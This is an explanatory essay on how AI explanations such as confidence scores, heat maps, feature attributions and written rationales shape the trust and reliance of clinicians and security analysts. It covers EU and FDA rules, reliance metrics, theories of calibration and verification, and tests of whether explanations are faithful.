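# How AI explanations affect the trust of clinicians and security analysts

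## What operators see, and how over-trust and under-trust are measured

AI systems now sort, score and diagnose cases in hospitals and in security operations centres (SOCs), the teams that monitor an organisation's computer systems and investigate security alerts. Many of these systems show an explanation of what their output, such as a diagnosis, a risk score or a verdict on an alert, is based on. The operator, a clinician or a security analyst, then decides whether to act on the output. Developers add explanations so that operators will follow the output when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. In experiments, some explanations have helped people accept good advice they would otherwise have rejected, and some have made people more likely to accept bad advice.

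### Two decisions

*The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (Ankolekar, 2026) describes a case in which an AI system flags a nodule on a lung scan and gives it an 87% probability of being malignant. The radiologist sees this score and a heat map of the parts of the image that most influenced the output. Suppose she must choose between recommending a biopsy, ordering a later scan and leaving the nodule alone. She may put a healthy patient through an invasive procedure if she follows a wrong score, or leave a cancer to grow if she overrules a correct one.

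In a hypothetical SOC alert, a laptop in the finance department runs an encoded script at 02:14 and contacts a server for the first time. The AI system labels the event benign with 91% confidence, with a note that the script resembles the company's backup software. In alert triage, the analyst must dismiss the alert, investigate it or escalate it to a colleague. An analyst who dismisses the alert because of a wrong label leaves an intruder inside the network, while one who ignores a right label spends an hour on a backup job as other alerts wait.

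Clinicians and security analysts make similar decisions under different conditions, and those differences affect how far each should follow the AI. An analyst with a long queue may have a minute or two for a routine alert. Clinicians' time varies more. A team planning cancer treatment may have days, while an emergency physician may only have time to read the score.

How often a model's warnings are right depends on the base rate, the share of cases in which the disease or attack is present. Suppose a model catches 90% of true cases and wrongly flags 10% of the others. If 200 of 1,000 patients referred with suspicious symptoms are ill, the model flags 180 of them and 80 healthy people, so 69% of its warnings are right. If 10 of 1,000 security alerts are real attacks, it flags 9 attacks and 99 harmless events, so only 8% of its warnings are right. Its overall accuracy is 90% in both cases.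 An analyst is therefore sensible to doubt each warning, while a clinician in the referral clinic who did the same would often reject good advice. Population screening is closer to the SOC in this respect, since few of the people screened have the disease.

Operators also differ in how soon they learn the outcome of a case. A biopsy shows within days or weeks whether the nodule is malignant, but if the radiologist doesn't order one, she may not find out for years, or ever. Analysts seldom return to alerts they dismiss, so they may discover a wrong dismissal only when the intrusion causes visible damage. Operators who rarely find out how a case ended have little chance to learn from experience which kinds of cases the AI gets wrong.

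Finally, security analysts face adversaries who try to look benign, and clinicians diagnosing a tumour do not. An attacker can name a malicious program after a legitimate one, for instance, which may shape both the AI's output and the explanation beside it. Researchers have run many controlled experiments with clinicians but few with security analysts. Because the two settings differ so much, a result from the clinic is only a hypothesis about the SOC until someone tests it there.

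### The forms of explanation

Six forms recur in both workplaces. The table gives invented samples of each.

| Form | Sample from a clinic | Sample from a SOC |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | "Malignant: 87%" | "Benign: 91%" |
| Feature attribution | "High sepsis risk: lactate +0.21, heart rate +0.12, age +0.05" | "Suspicious: new server +0.34, login at 02:14 +0.18, signed program −0.10" |
| Heat map | A red patch over the upper edge of the nodule | Dark shading on the log lines that raised the score |
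| Example-based | "Three most similar past scans: two malignant, one benign" | "From the usual location, this login would have scored low" |
| Chain-of-thought | "The edges are irregular and the nodule has grown since March, so malignancy is likely" | "The backup tool also encodes its scripts, and the server is its vendor's, so this is benign" |
| Citations | "Lung nodule guideline, section on solid nodules" | "Firewall log, line 4112; vendor's list of servers" |

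A confidence score is an explanation only in a loose sense, because it gives the operator a degree of certainty without a reason for it. Ankolekar's radiologist faces this problem when her patient asks why the computer "thinks" it is cancer. Feature attribution, commonly done with SHAP or LIME, scores how much each input contributed to the output, but doesn't show how the inputs interacted or why a particular threshold mattered. A heat map is feature attribution for images. As Ankolekar points out, it shows which region carried weight but not how the model interpreted that region. The red patch on the nodule would look the same whether the model had responded to the irregular edge or to a blood vessel behind it.

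Example-based explanations compare the present case with similar past cases, or with an altered version of itself that would have changed the output. A chain-of-thought explanation is a step-by-step rationale that a language model writes in prose. It is the most similar of the six to what a colleague might offer. Citations point to material outside the model, so an operator with time to open the guideline or the log can check them.

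Researchers call an explanation plausible if it sounds right to its reader and faithful if it accurately describes what drove the output. Any type of explanation can be plausible without being faithful, and operators usually have no direct way to tell when this is the case.

### What regulators ask for

Developers also add explanations because of regulation. The EU AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, and Ankolekar expects these to include many medical systems, particularly software that counts as a medical device. Article 13, in its 2024 wording, requires providers (the companies that develop a system) to make it transparent enough for deployers, such as hospitals, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to interpret the output, override it, and remain aware of "the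 possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the Act calls automation bias. The Act lists this awareness among the abilities that overseers must have as a result of how the provider supplies the system. *EU AI Act automation bias* (2026), an online check of claims about the Act, therefore reads the clause too narrowly when it treats it as a duty on deployers to make staff aware and not as a constraint on design. Neither article prescribes a form of explanation.

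These duties do not apply yet. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and delayed them by fixed periods. The explainer *Digital Omnibus on AI* puts the delay at 16 months for the uses in the Act's Annex III and 12 months for the regulated products in Annex I, so the duties start on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Medical-device software normally follows the later date. Most SOC tools are not classed as high-risk, because recital 55 of the 2024 text excludes components used only for cybersecurity from the safety components of critical infrastructure.

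In the United States, the incentive to explain comes from the definition of a medical device. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is non-binding guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on which software for health professionals falls outside that definition. The current text dates from 29 January 2026 and replaced a version of 6 January, according to the transcript in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026). To fall outside the definition, software must meet four statutory criteria. The first three are that it must not analyse medical images or signals, must work from medical information such as symptoms and test results, and must support recommendations to a professional. The fourth is that it must enable the professional to independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

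For that purpose, according to the research training provider CITI Program, FDA recommends a plain-language account of the inputs, development data, validation results and known limitations. FDA also warns of automation bias, especially in urgent settings, and says that software for time-critical decisions may not leave enough time for review. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), on the 6 January version, criticises FDA for leaving "time critical" undefined. The 29 January version at least gives an example. FDA does not intend to enforce device rules on software that estimates a patient's future cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but the same software remains a regulated device if it predicts an event within the next 24 hours. The system that flagged the lung nodule is also a device,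 whatever explanation accompanies it, because it analyses an image. The American incentive therefore applies mainly to risk scores and text-based tools.

Both regimes assume that a professional who can see the basis of an output can catch its errors. To test whether professionals actually catch them, researchers need to measure how operators behave.

### Trust is an attitude, reliance is behaviour

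In this field, trust is how far an operator expects the AI's output to be right, and reliance is whether the operator acts on it. Researchers measure trust with questionnaires and reliance by recording decisions. Either can occur without the other. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a client who does not trust a bank adviser but concludes that following the advice is still the best option. A client may also trust the adviser in general but reject a particular recommendation.

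In *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025) criticise studies that measured developers' trust by the share of code suggestions they accepted. Developers may also accept code because they are short of time, and many use assistants whose accuracy they distrust. Time pressure might similarly lead a security analyst with forty alerts waiting to dismiss one based on the AI's label.

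*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants' stated willingness to rely on the AI correlated only moderately with how often they followed its advice (r = 0.425), accounting for about 18% of the variation. Participants who used the AI's explanations more reported more willingness to rely on it, while those who used the underlying evidence more reported less. These correlations don't show whether reading evidence makes people sceptical or sceptical people read evidence.

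A trust score also doesn't show whether the AI deserved the trust. Theorists call the match between trust and the AI's actual capability "calibration". In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately.

### Counting the errors

Over-reliance means following the AI's output when it is wrong. Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring it when it is right. Over-trust and under-trust are the corresponding attitudes. Reliance is appropriate when an operator follows right outputs and rejects wrong ones. Automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than its reliability warrants, is one source of over-reliance. Both problems occur in medicine. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues,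 2026) cites examples of biased models misleading clinicians, and studies of second-opinion systems in which discarding correct advice was the more common failure.

The simplest way to count is to compare final answers with the AI's output, separately for right and wrong outputs. Schemmer and colleagues object that agreement can be a coincidence. A radiologist who would have called the nodule malignant anyway has not relied on anything when the AI's output is also "malignant". In their procedure the participant answers alone, then sees the output, then answers again. They set aside every case in which the first answer and the output agree, and calculate two shares from the rest:

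- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases in which the operator switched to the AI's right answer ÷ all cases in which the operator was first wrong and the AI right.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases in which the operator kept their own right answer ÷ all cases in which the operator was first right and the AI wrong.

RAIR and RSR both range from 0 to 100%. A low RAIR indicates under-reliance, and a low RSR indicates over-reliance. Expecting 100% on both is unrealistic because some AI errors are random, with no pattern that would help an operator recognise them.

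An invented set of 100 cases, each with two possible answers, shows why it takes both numbers.

| Operator's first answer | AI's output | Cases | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Right | Right | 45 | 45 | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The operator switches in 30 of the 40 cases where switching helps, so RAIR is 75%. In the 10 cases where the AI is wrong and the operator had the right answer, the operator keeps it in 4, so RSR is 40%. The operator would have got 55 cases right alone, but gets 79 right with the AI. Researchers who reported only accuracy would record a gain of 24 cases and might well call the tool a success. That net gain hides 6 correct decisions that the operator gave up for wrong ones. Average accuracy would be a poor measure of the harm if those 6 cases were cancers or intrusions.

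Suppose a new explanation makes the output more persuasive, raising RAIR to 90% and lowering RSR to 10%. The operator gains 36 cases and loses 9, and accuracy rises again, to 82%. By the usual measure the explanation has worked, although over-reliance has grown by half. Now suppose the first operator, with RAIR and RSR unchanged, has a month with 20 disagreements in which the AI is right and 30 in which it is wrong. The operator gains 15 cases and loses 18, and would have done better without the AI. An attacker who learns how to fool the model can cause this deliberately.

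Schemmer and colleagues also require the operator and AI together to outperform each of them alone before they count reliance as appropriate overall. The AI in the table is right in 85 cases alone, and the operator with its help is right in 79, so the operator's reliance does not meet this condition despite the large improvement.

Studies count over-reliance in different ways. Raees and Papangelis found ten that counted it across all wrong outputs and ten that used the narrower method of Schemmer and colleagues. In the table, the broad count gives 11 cases of over-reliance out of 15 wrong outputs (73%), including five in which the operator was wrong from the start. The narrow count excludes those five and gives 6 out of 10 (60%), so two papers could report different rates for identical behaviour.

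### What the two numbers have picked up so far

Schemmer and colleagues tried their measure on 200 people recruited online. Each participant judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with help from a model that was 86% accurate in general but wrong on half of the selected reviews. One group saw only the model's prediction, while the other also saw the words that most influenced it, as highlighted by LIME. RAIR was 29.6% without the highlighting and 38.9% with it (p = 0.05), while RSR was 71.9% without it and 69.5% with it. Average trust hardly differed, at 4.45 and 4.40 on a seven-point scale, so a questionnaire alone would not have revealed the effect.

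They concluded that the explanation reduced under-reliance without simply making people more compliant. The evidence for the reduction is borderline. The evidence that people didn't simply become more compliant is even weaker, because the reported standard errors are also consistent with a ten-point fall in RSR.

In other experiments, the two shares did not rise together. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), participants who saw example-based explanations had a higher RAIR than those who saw feature attributions, but their RSR was somewhere between 1.0% and 24.6% lower than that of participants who saw no explanation. Examples made people more likely to accept the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons.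 When the AI was wrong, participants overrode it in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The small gain came from people accepting correct advice more often, and there was no sign that they had become better at spotting errors.

Most of this work used neither clinicians nor analysts. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 recruited lay people or crowd workers and seven simulated the AI, though researchers have since measured RAIR and RSR in physicians. RAIR and RSR are also hard to measure at many workplaces, because they require the operator's answer before seeing the output, and the score is already on the screen when the case opens. The records of such a hospital or SOC can show how often operators agreed with a wrong output, but not how many of those errors they would have made without it.

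## How an explanation could correct trust or inflate it

In most experiments with lay people so far, explanations made people accept more of the AI's advice without making them better at spotting its errors. Several theories predict when this happens and what sort of explanation would do better. They differ on whether an explanation changes the operator's general opinion of the AI, their belief about the case in front of them, the effort needed to check the advice, or their idea of how the AI works.

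### Matching trust to reliability

The oldest of these ideas comes from research on cockpits and control rooms. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse of automation, or over-reliance, from disuse, the neglect of automation that could help. They attributed much disuse to false alarms, which multiply when designers set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives examples of both misuse and disuse. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty didn't intervene when a navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers, which undermined the benefits of the automation.

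Lee and See attribute both errors partly to poor calibration, a mismatch between an operator's trust and what the automation can do. Trust can be calibrated on average and still be wrong for particular kinds of cases. Suppose an AI is right about 95% of large lung nodules and 65% of small ones, and half the nodules are small. A radiologist who expects it to be right 80% of the time is calibrated overall, but she trusts it too much on small nodules and too little on large ones. In Lee and See's terms, her trust has poor resolution, because large differences in capability produce little or no difference in trust. An explanation could help her by showing which kind of case she is looking at, even if her average trust stayed the same.

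Lee and See also distinguish three kinds of information on which people base trust: performance (how well the automation has done), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it for). Feature attributions, heat maps and written rationales are about process. Lee and See recommend showing process alongside past performance and how that performance varies with the situation. Their first recommendation is to "design for appropriate trust, not greater trust".

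Features unrelated to capability can also inflate trust. Studies have found that pilots were more inclined to follow an aid's advice blindly when it included detailed pictures, and that people found websites more credible if they listed a physical address and showed photographs of the organisation. Appearance can also improve calibration if designers tie it to reliability. In one detection task, the display varied the brightness of sources according to their reliability, and participants gave the reliable ones more weight.

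In the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, people seemed to accept more correct advice when given explanations, while their average trust barely changed. This is hard to explain by calibration alone, which would have explanations change reliance by changing trust. Lee and See themselves hold that trust guides reliance but does not determine it. Their account also concerns attitudes that develop over many cases, and offers less guidance on what a reader should conclude from one explanation.

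### Fluency as evidence

A fluent rationale doesn't help a reader decide whether to follow an AI that is equally likely to give one when it is right and when it is wrong. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time and gives a fluent rationale for 90% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 cases, 72 are right and fluent and 18 are wrong and fluent. When the rationale is fluent, the chance that the AI is right is therefore 72 out of 90, or 80%, the same as before the reader saw the rationale.

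If the reader assumes that only 45% of wrong answers sound fluent, she expects 9 wrong but fluent cases instead of 18, so her belief that a fluent answer is right rises to 72 out of 81, or 89%. Her reasoning is valid, but wrong answers sound fluent twice as often as she assumes. If only 30% of wrong answers actually sounded fluent, a belief of 92% would be justified.

| How often wrong answers sound fluent | Belief after a fluent rationale | Belief after a clumsy rationale |
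|---|---|---|
| 90% (the truth in this example) | 80% | 80% |
| 45% (what the reader assumes) | 89% | 42% |
| 30% (a more informative AI) | 92% | 36% |

A reader who treats fluent writing as a sign that the AI is right must also treat awkward writing as a sign that it is wrong. This false assumption makes her trust the AI too much in most cases, but far too little in the few cases when the rationale is awkward. The last column shows that her belief that the AI is right then falls to 42%, although it is still right 80% of the time.

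Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) build a formal model on this idea in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*. They assume that a language model's rationales are equally good on average for right and wrong answers, because it writes each rationale from the answer it has chosen, without access to the truth. Readers still give the recommended answer extra weight, multiplying its odds by exp(λq), where q is how good the explanation seems and λ is how susceptible the reader is. The reader in the example turns odds of 4 to 1 into 8 to 1, so the multiplier is 2. The formal model predicts that explanations will help when the AI is right and do harm when it is wrong, and Khanna and colleagues found that pattern among medical students.

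They also work backwards from a reader's change of mind to the accuracy she must have attributed to the AI. Let p be her belief in the recommended option beforehand, π her belief in it afterwards, and r her average prior belief in each of the other options. Then

implied accuracy = πr ÷ (πr + p(1 − π)).

In one of the paper's examples, a physician is choosing between five options, and their confidence in one of them rises from 30% to 85% after the AI recommends it. The paper says this shift implies that the physician treated the AI as about 85% accurate, but its formula gives 77%. The AI was actually right 73% of the time, and a physician who assumed that accuracy would have moved to 82%. Most of the shift is therefore justified, and a large shift towards the AI's recommendation is not in itself a sign of over-trust.

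People may take fluency as a sign of accuracy because in other people it often is one, as a colleague who is guessing tends to hesitate. In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue that chain-of-thought explanations imitate the signs by which people recognise a competent reasoner. In their view, people defer when they also believe that the machine knows more than they do, and its reasons then replace their own weighing of the evidence. Human-like language alone isn't enough, since there are plenty of humans whose judgement we wouldn't follow. They cite a study in which some participants saw an explanation that contradicted known medical facts and concluded that "the model must know something I don't". This is a position paper with no new data, so it offers a plausible reason for the reader's mistake but doesn't measure it.

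The weakest part of the Bayesian account is the premise that rationales for right and wrong answers are equally good. A wrong answer may need a false statement to support it, and a reader who knows the subject could notice the error. Researchers can test the premise by asking experts who don't know the right answers to rate both sets of rationales. If the rationales for wrong answers scored lower, some extra trust in a good rationale would be justified. The account would fail more completely if fluent rationales didn't change readers' beliefs.

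### Checking has to be cheaper than solving

Fluency matters less if the reader can check the claims in the rationale. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) treat over-reliance as a choice about effort. A person can solve the problem alone, check the AI's answer or simply accept it. Accepting takes no effort but risks an error. An explanation should reduce over-reliance only if it makes checking much easier. People have little reason to read an explanation if reading it takes as much work as doing the task.

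Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 731 people recruited online. Participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some also saw the AI's proposed path highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, that path went through a wall. The highlighting made no clear difference to over-reliance in small and medium mazes, although the researchers had expected it to help in the medium ones. It reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, which were grids of 50 by 50 squares.

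Other variations also fitted the theory. Written directions ("left, left, up") described the same path but were laborious to follow on the maze, and participants who saw them over-relied about as much as those who saw no explanation. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, though only 15 people saw this version. Over-reliance also fell when a correct answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent, which suggests that participants could check more carefully when the reward was higher.

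Fok and Weld (2023) argue more generally, in *In Search of Verifiability*, that an explanation helps people make better decisions only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. They compare a good explanation to a solution for a hard mathematical puzzle, which may take a long time to find but is quick to check. They consider faithfulness secondary in a single decision, because a reader may be able to confirm the answer using a rationale the AI made up afterwards, but not using a faithful list of the model's numerical weights that nobody can work through.

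Fok and Weld classified 29 tasks from earlier studies. In the five where the explanation let people verify the AI's recommendation, people with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also happened when people saw just the recommendation and a confidence score. The split is clear, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations counted as verifiable after the results were public. None of the 29 tasks was alert triage, and the only clinical one, sepsis treatment, had explanations that did not allow verification.

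Few explanations in a clinic or a SOC resemble the highlighted maze. In one of the medical cases Khanna and colleagues used, a 68-year-old man who has had a heart attack needs a drug for his blood fats. The AI gives atorvastatin, a statin, a 70% chance of being the right choice and fenofibrate 30%. The rationale lists his test results and gives his high risk as the reason to start with the statin. A reader can confirm in seconds that the test results match the case, but the answer depends on whether a statin should come first when his triglycerides are so high, and she needs the knowledge the question is testing to judge that.

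The radiologist assessing the lung nodule can see whether the heat map covers it. If the red patch lies outside the lung, she has good reason to doubt the score. If it lies on the nodule, she knows only that the model used a relevant part of the image, and a biopsy is still the real test of whether the nodule is cancerous. If the rationale is that the nodule has grown since March, she can check more, because she can measure it on the March scan and compare. An emergency physician who has time to read only the score can't check the heat map or the rationale.

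The security analyst can easily confirm the attribution "new server +0.34" in the logs, but this settles little because harmless programs also contact new servers. The claim that the server belongs to the backup vendor is more useful if the analyst can check the address against the vendor's list, which may take a minute, while a full investigation could take twenty. A matching program name proves little because an attacker can copy it, but a valid digital signature from the vendor is much harder to fake.

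Some explanations can also show that an AI's answer is right but not that it is wrong. Fok and Weld point out that if the AI draws a path through a wall of a maze, its reasoning has failed, but the maze may still have a way out. Similarly, a physician who finds a mistake in a rationale may reject a diagnosis that was right for other reasons. Even if she doesn't, she has to work out the case from the beginning and has saved no time. When the outcome depends partly on chance, such as whether a patient will have a heart attack next year, no explanation can let her verify the prediction in advance.

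Experts save the least time in cases where advice could help them most. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) observes that advice can improve an expert's judgement only when it contradicts that judgement, and that experts in high-stakes work spend significant time reconciling the two. A clinician under pressure can avoid spending that time by accepting the AI's answer or by ignoring it. The verification account therefore predicts both over-reliance and under-reliance, depending on which shortcut people prefer.

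People may also rely on an explanation instead of checking the evidence. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) gave 208 lay participants an AI's verdicts on factual claims, with the underlying documents one click away. Participants mostly named the documents as their most useful source, but they used them less when they also had a written explanation. They went back to the documents when the explanation seemed insufficient or flawed. That helps people catch wrong verdicts whose explanations are visibly flawed, but they may accept a wrong verdict that is explained well. *Prompting in the Dark* (2025) likewise reports that, in a data-labelling task, people who saw a language model's explanations agreed more with its labels. It also notes that reading and verifying such text is demanding.

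Effort alone doesn't explain the results on surface appearance, since a photograph doesn't make anything easier to check. The maze experiments are evidence against the idea that any explanation raises trust, because the written directions didn't increase over-reliance. But directions like "left, left, up" aren't very persuasive. An experiment that varied both the fluency of a rationale and the effort needed to check it would better distinguish the two theories.

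Making AI output easier to check may not be enough in a team either. In the simulation in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026), people who saw others using AI output without checking it gradually stopped checking too. Making checks easier didn't reduce the harm from the resulting errors in this setting, but making colleagues' checks visible restored checking almost completely. Nobody has yet fitted the model to workplace data.

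### Knowing where the AI fails

With experience, operators form a mental model of the AI, which they use to predict when it will go wrong. Fok and Weld give the example of a camera's automatic exposure, which is usually accurate but errs in snow. Experienced photographers recognise snowy scenes and override it without checking its calculation each time. Lee and See similarly report that people continued to rely on faulty industrial automation if they knew about the fault beforehand, and that a small fault with unpredictable effects damaged trust more than a large but constant one.

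On this account, an explanation helps with later cases. A radiologist who notices that the heat map often highlights a blood vessel when the score is wrong can be more careful with scores for nodules near vessels, even without a heat map. This works only if the explanation describes the AI accurately.

*Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza et al., 2013) divides an explanation's accuracy into soundness (nothing it says is false) and completeness (it leaves out nothing relevant). A sepsis explanation that lists "lactate +0.21, heart rate +0.12, age +0.05" is sound if those are the model's true contributions, but incomplete if it omits that the model learned from very few patients on dialysis. An explanation that covers every input but says the model simply adds them up, when it actually combines them in a more complicated way, is closer to complete but unsound.

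In a small study of a music recommender, Kulesza and colleagues found that completeness did more than soundness to improve people's mental models. Very unsound explanations were also more tiring to use and lost people's trust. These results may not carry over to clinicians or analysts, because a music listener has time to explore and loses little from a bad recommendation. Complete explanations also take longer to check. An analyst with two minutes for an alert can't read a full account of the detection model, but she could study one in training and use a short, checkable explanation on shift.

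People may also overestimate what they have learned. Rozenblit and Keil (2002), in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, asked participants how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. Participants' ratings fell after they tried to write out, step by step, how each device worked. Rozenblit and Keil call this overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth, and found it larger for explanations than for knowledge of facts or procedures.

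An AI explanation could create the same illusion. An analyst who reads "new server +0.34, login at 02:14 +0.18" may feel that she understands the detector. She could test this by predicting whether it would flag the same login at noon, or from a known server, but the scores for one case aren't enough to work that out. A written rationale adds another source of confusion, because most of it is about the disease or the attack rather than the AI. The argument for atorvastatin might help a student understand blood fats but not which patients the AI tends to choose the wrong drug for, and she may mistake the first kind of understanding for the second.

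Researchers can test this account by asking people to predict the AI's output, and especially its errors, on cases they haven't seen. If people who had read explanations predicted no better than people who had only seen which past outputs were right, the explanations would have added nothing to the track record. Lack and colleagues, drawing on the ethicist Alex John London, doubt that clinicians need to understand the mechanism. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work, because trials have shown whom they help. By the same reasoning, someone has to measure the AI's weakness on small nodules and the radiologist needs to know about it, but she doesn't necessarily need to know its cause.

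### When doubt is reasonable

Under all of these accounts, an operator can be right to be sceptical. Suppose a SOC's detection system examines 1,000,000 events, of which 100 are malicious. If it detects 99% of the malicious events and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the others, it produces 99 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so only about 9% of its alerts are real. An analyst who expects any given alert to be false is well calibrated.

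The analyst's trust should also depend on the type of output. Only one of the roughly 999,000 events without an alert is malicious, so she can doubt the system's alerts and still assume that an event without one is harmless, at least until attackers learn what the system misses. A single trust score for the whole system would hide this difference.

Whether the analyst under-relies on the AI depends on what she does after doubting an alert. If she investigates it, she finds out whether it is real. If she dismisses all 1,099 alerts because most are false, she will be right about 91% of them and miss 99 attacks. The field normally counts each of those 99 mistaken dismissals as under-reliance. Fok and Weld object to judging decisions by outcomes that nobody could have known. They propose to call reliance appropriate if people follow the AI whenever they can expect it to do better than they would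 themselves. The two definitions can classify the same dismissal differently, so an error count alone doesn't show whether the analyst was careless.

Whether she should investigate depends on how long it takes and how much harm an attack would do. If 9% of alerts are real attacks, she investigates about 11 alerts for each attack she finds. At 20 minutes per alert, that takes 3 hours and 40 minutes, a small burden compared with the damage most intrusions cause. But investigating all 1,099 alerts would take 366 hours. If they arrive in one day, a small team can't investigate them all and will have to dismiss some.

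An explanation could help here by separating real attacks from false alarms. Suppose each alert came with a claim the analyst could check in a minute, and these checks let her dismiss 900 of the false alarms and none of the real attacks. She would have 199 alerts left, half of them real, and her total work would fall to about 85 hours. If every alert instead came with an equally fluent rationale, she would have 1,099 persuasive alerts, of which 9% would still be real.

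Clinicians also have reason for caution because others may judge how they reached a decision. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) simulates a clinician who weighs the benefits of AI against cases in which she would have been right without it. If reviewers would blame her heavily for deferring to the AI, she may do better not to use it, even where it improves outcomes. Using it becomes worthwhile again if that penalty is halved, on the theory that a clinician who consults an explanation is using the AI only as a source of information. According to the paper, reviewers of AI image reading probably would not be so lenient, since they would already have concluded that her own judgement was correct. Refusing to use AI might then be rational for her but leave some patients worse off.

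## Technical tests of whether explanations are faithful

An operator who uses explanations to learn where an AI fails needs them to be faithful, but she can't tell whether they are by reading them. A heat map may cover a nodule because the model used the nodule, or because the mapping method tends to highlight anything with a clear outline. Researchers can test faithfulness without human readers by changing the model or its input, running the model again, and comparing the result with what the explanation implied. Asking doctors whether an explanation looks right tests only its plausibility, and a faithful explanation should look odd if the model has learned something odd.

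### How the tests work

The most direct test removes the inputs that the explanation ranks highest. For the lung scan, a researcher blurs the red patch and runs the model again. If the score falls from 87% to 30%, the patch probably mattered. If blurring a patch of the same size elsewhere lowers the score at least as much, the heat map has probably highlighted the wrong region. But a scan with a blurred patch is unlike anything in the training data, so the score may also fall because the image is strange.

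Another test replaces the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, with random ones. A heat map that depends on what the model learned should then change completely. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) found that some popular methods produced much the same heat map before and after, because they were mostly tracing edges in the image. Passing this test shows only that the explanation depends on the model in some way.

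A stability test makes a small change that shouldn't matter, such as renaming a harmless file, and checks whether the explanation stays the same when the output does. Some methods can fail even when the input doesn't change. LIME, for instance, uses random variations of a case, so two runs on the same case can rank its inputs differently. Passing the test doesn't prove that a method is faithful, because the method can give the same wrong explanation every time.

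Researchers can also run several explanation methods on the same case. If SHAP ranks the new server first and LIME ranks the login time first, an analyst who sees only one ranking would get a misleadingly definite answer. The disagreement doesn't show which method is right, and both may be correct by their own definitions of importance.

The remaining test uses a planted shortcut. A model learns a shortcut when it relies on something that accompanies the right answer in its training data but has no real connection to it. A researcher can plant one by adding a small mark to the corner of every malignant scan before training. Once she has confirmed that the model's score depends on the mark, she knows that the heat map should highlight it. This makes the test the easiest to interpret, although real shortcuts may be subtler.

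### When a correct attribution misleads

An explanation can be accurate by its own definition and still give the reader a false expectation. Suppose a model estimates a patient's risk as 0.7 if signs A and B are both present, and 0.1 otherwise. For a patient with both signs, Shapley attribution, the method on which SHAP is based, adds the signs in every possible order and averages how much each one raises the estimate. Adding A before B raises it by 0, and adding A after B raises it by 0.6, so A gets 0.3, as does B. A reader could then expect the estimate to fall by 0.3 if A alone were absent, when it would fall by 0.6.

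The explanation is therefore "A +0.3, B +0.3", which correctly adds up to the rise from 0.1 to 0.7. A reader would naturally expect the risk to fall by 0.3 without A, leaving 0.4. It actually falls by 0.6, to 0.1. Two quite different models would have produced the same scores for this patient:

| How the model combines the signs | Risk with neither | Risk with one | Risk with both | Shapley scores | Risk after removing A |
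|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are needed | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 each | 0.1 |
| Either is enough | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 each | 0.7 |
| Each adds its share | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 each | 0.4 |

The same thing could happen in a SOC. Suppose A is an encoded script and B is a connection to a new server. An analyst who learns that the script is legitimate might subtract 0.3 from the score. Depending on the model, the correct amount to subtract could be all of the extra risk or none of it.

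A short explanation would also have to state how the signs combine, for example "A and B together add 0.6, and neither adds anything alone". One sentence is enough for two signs, but a model with 20 inputs has 190 pairs, and someone has to choose which to show. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes methods that score pairs or groups of words jointly because scores for single words miss such interactions.

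### Heat maps and security models

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared seven heat-map methods with outlines that radiologists had drawn around signs of disease. All seven located the disease less accurately than a separate group of radiologists did, and they did worst on small or irregularly shaped findings. A heat map may match the outlines poorly because it misrepresents what the model used, or because it correctly shows that the model used something other than the disease. The result therefore doesn't establish that heat maps are unfaithful, though it is often taken as evidence that they are. Radiologists have reason to be wary in both cases, but a developer would need to fix the heat-map method in the first and the model in the second.

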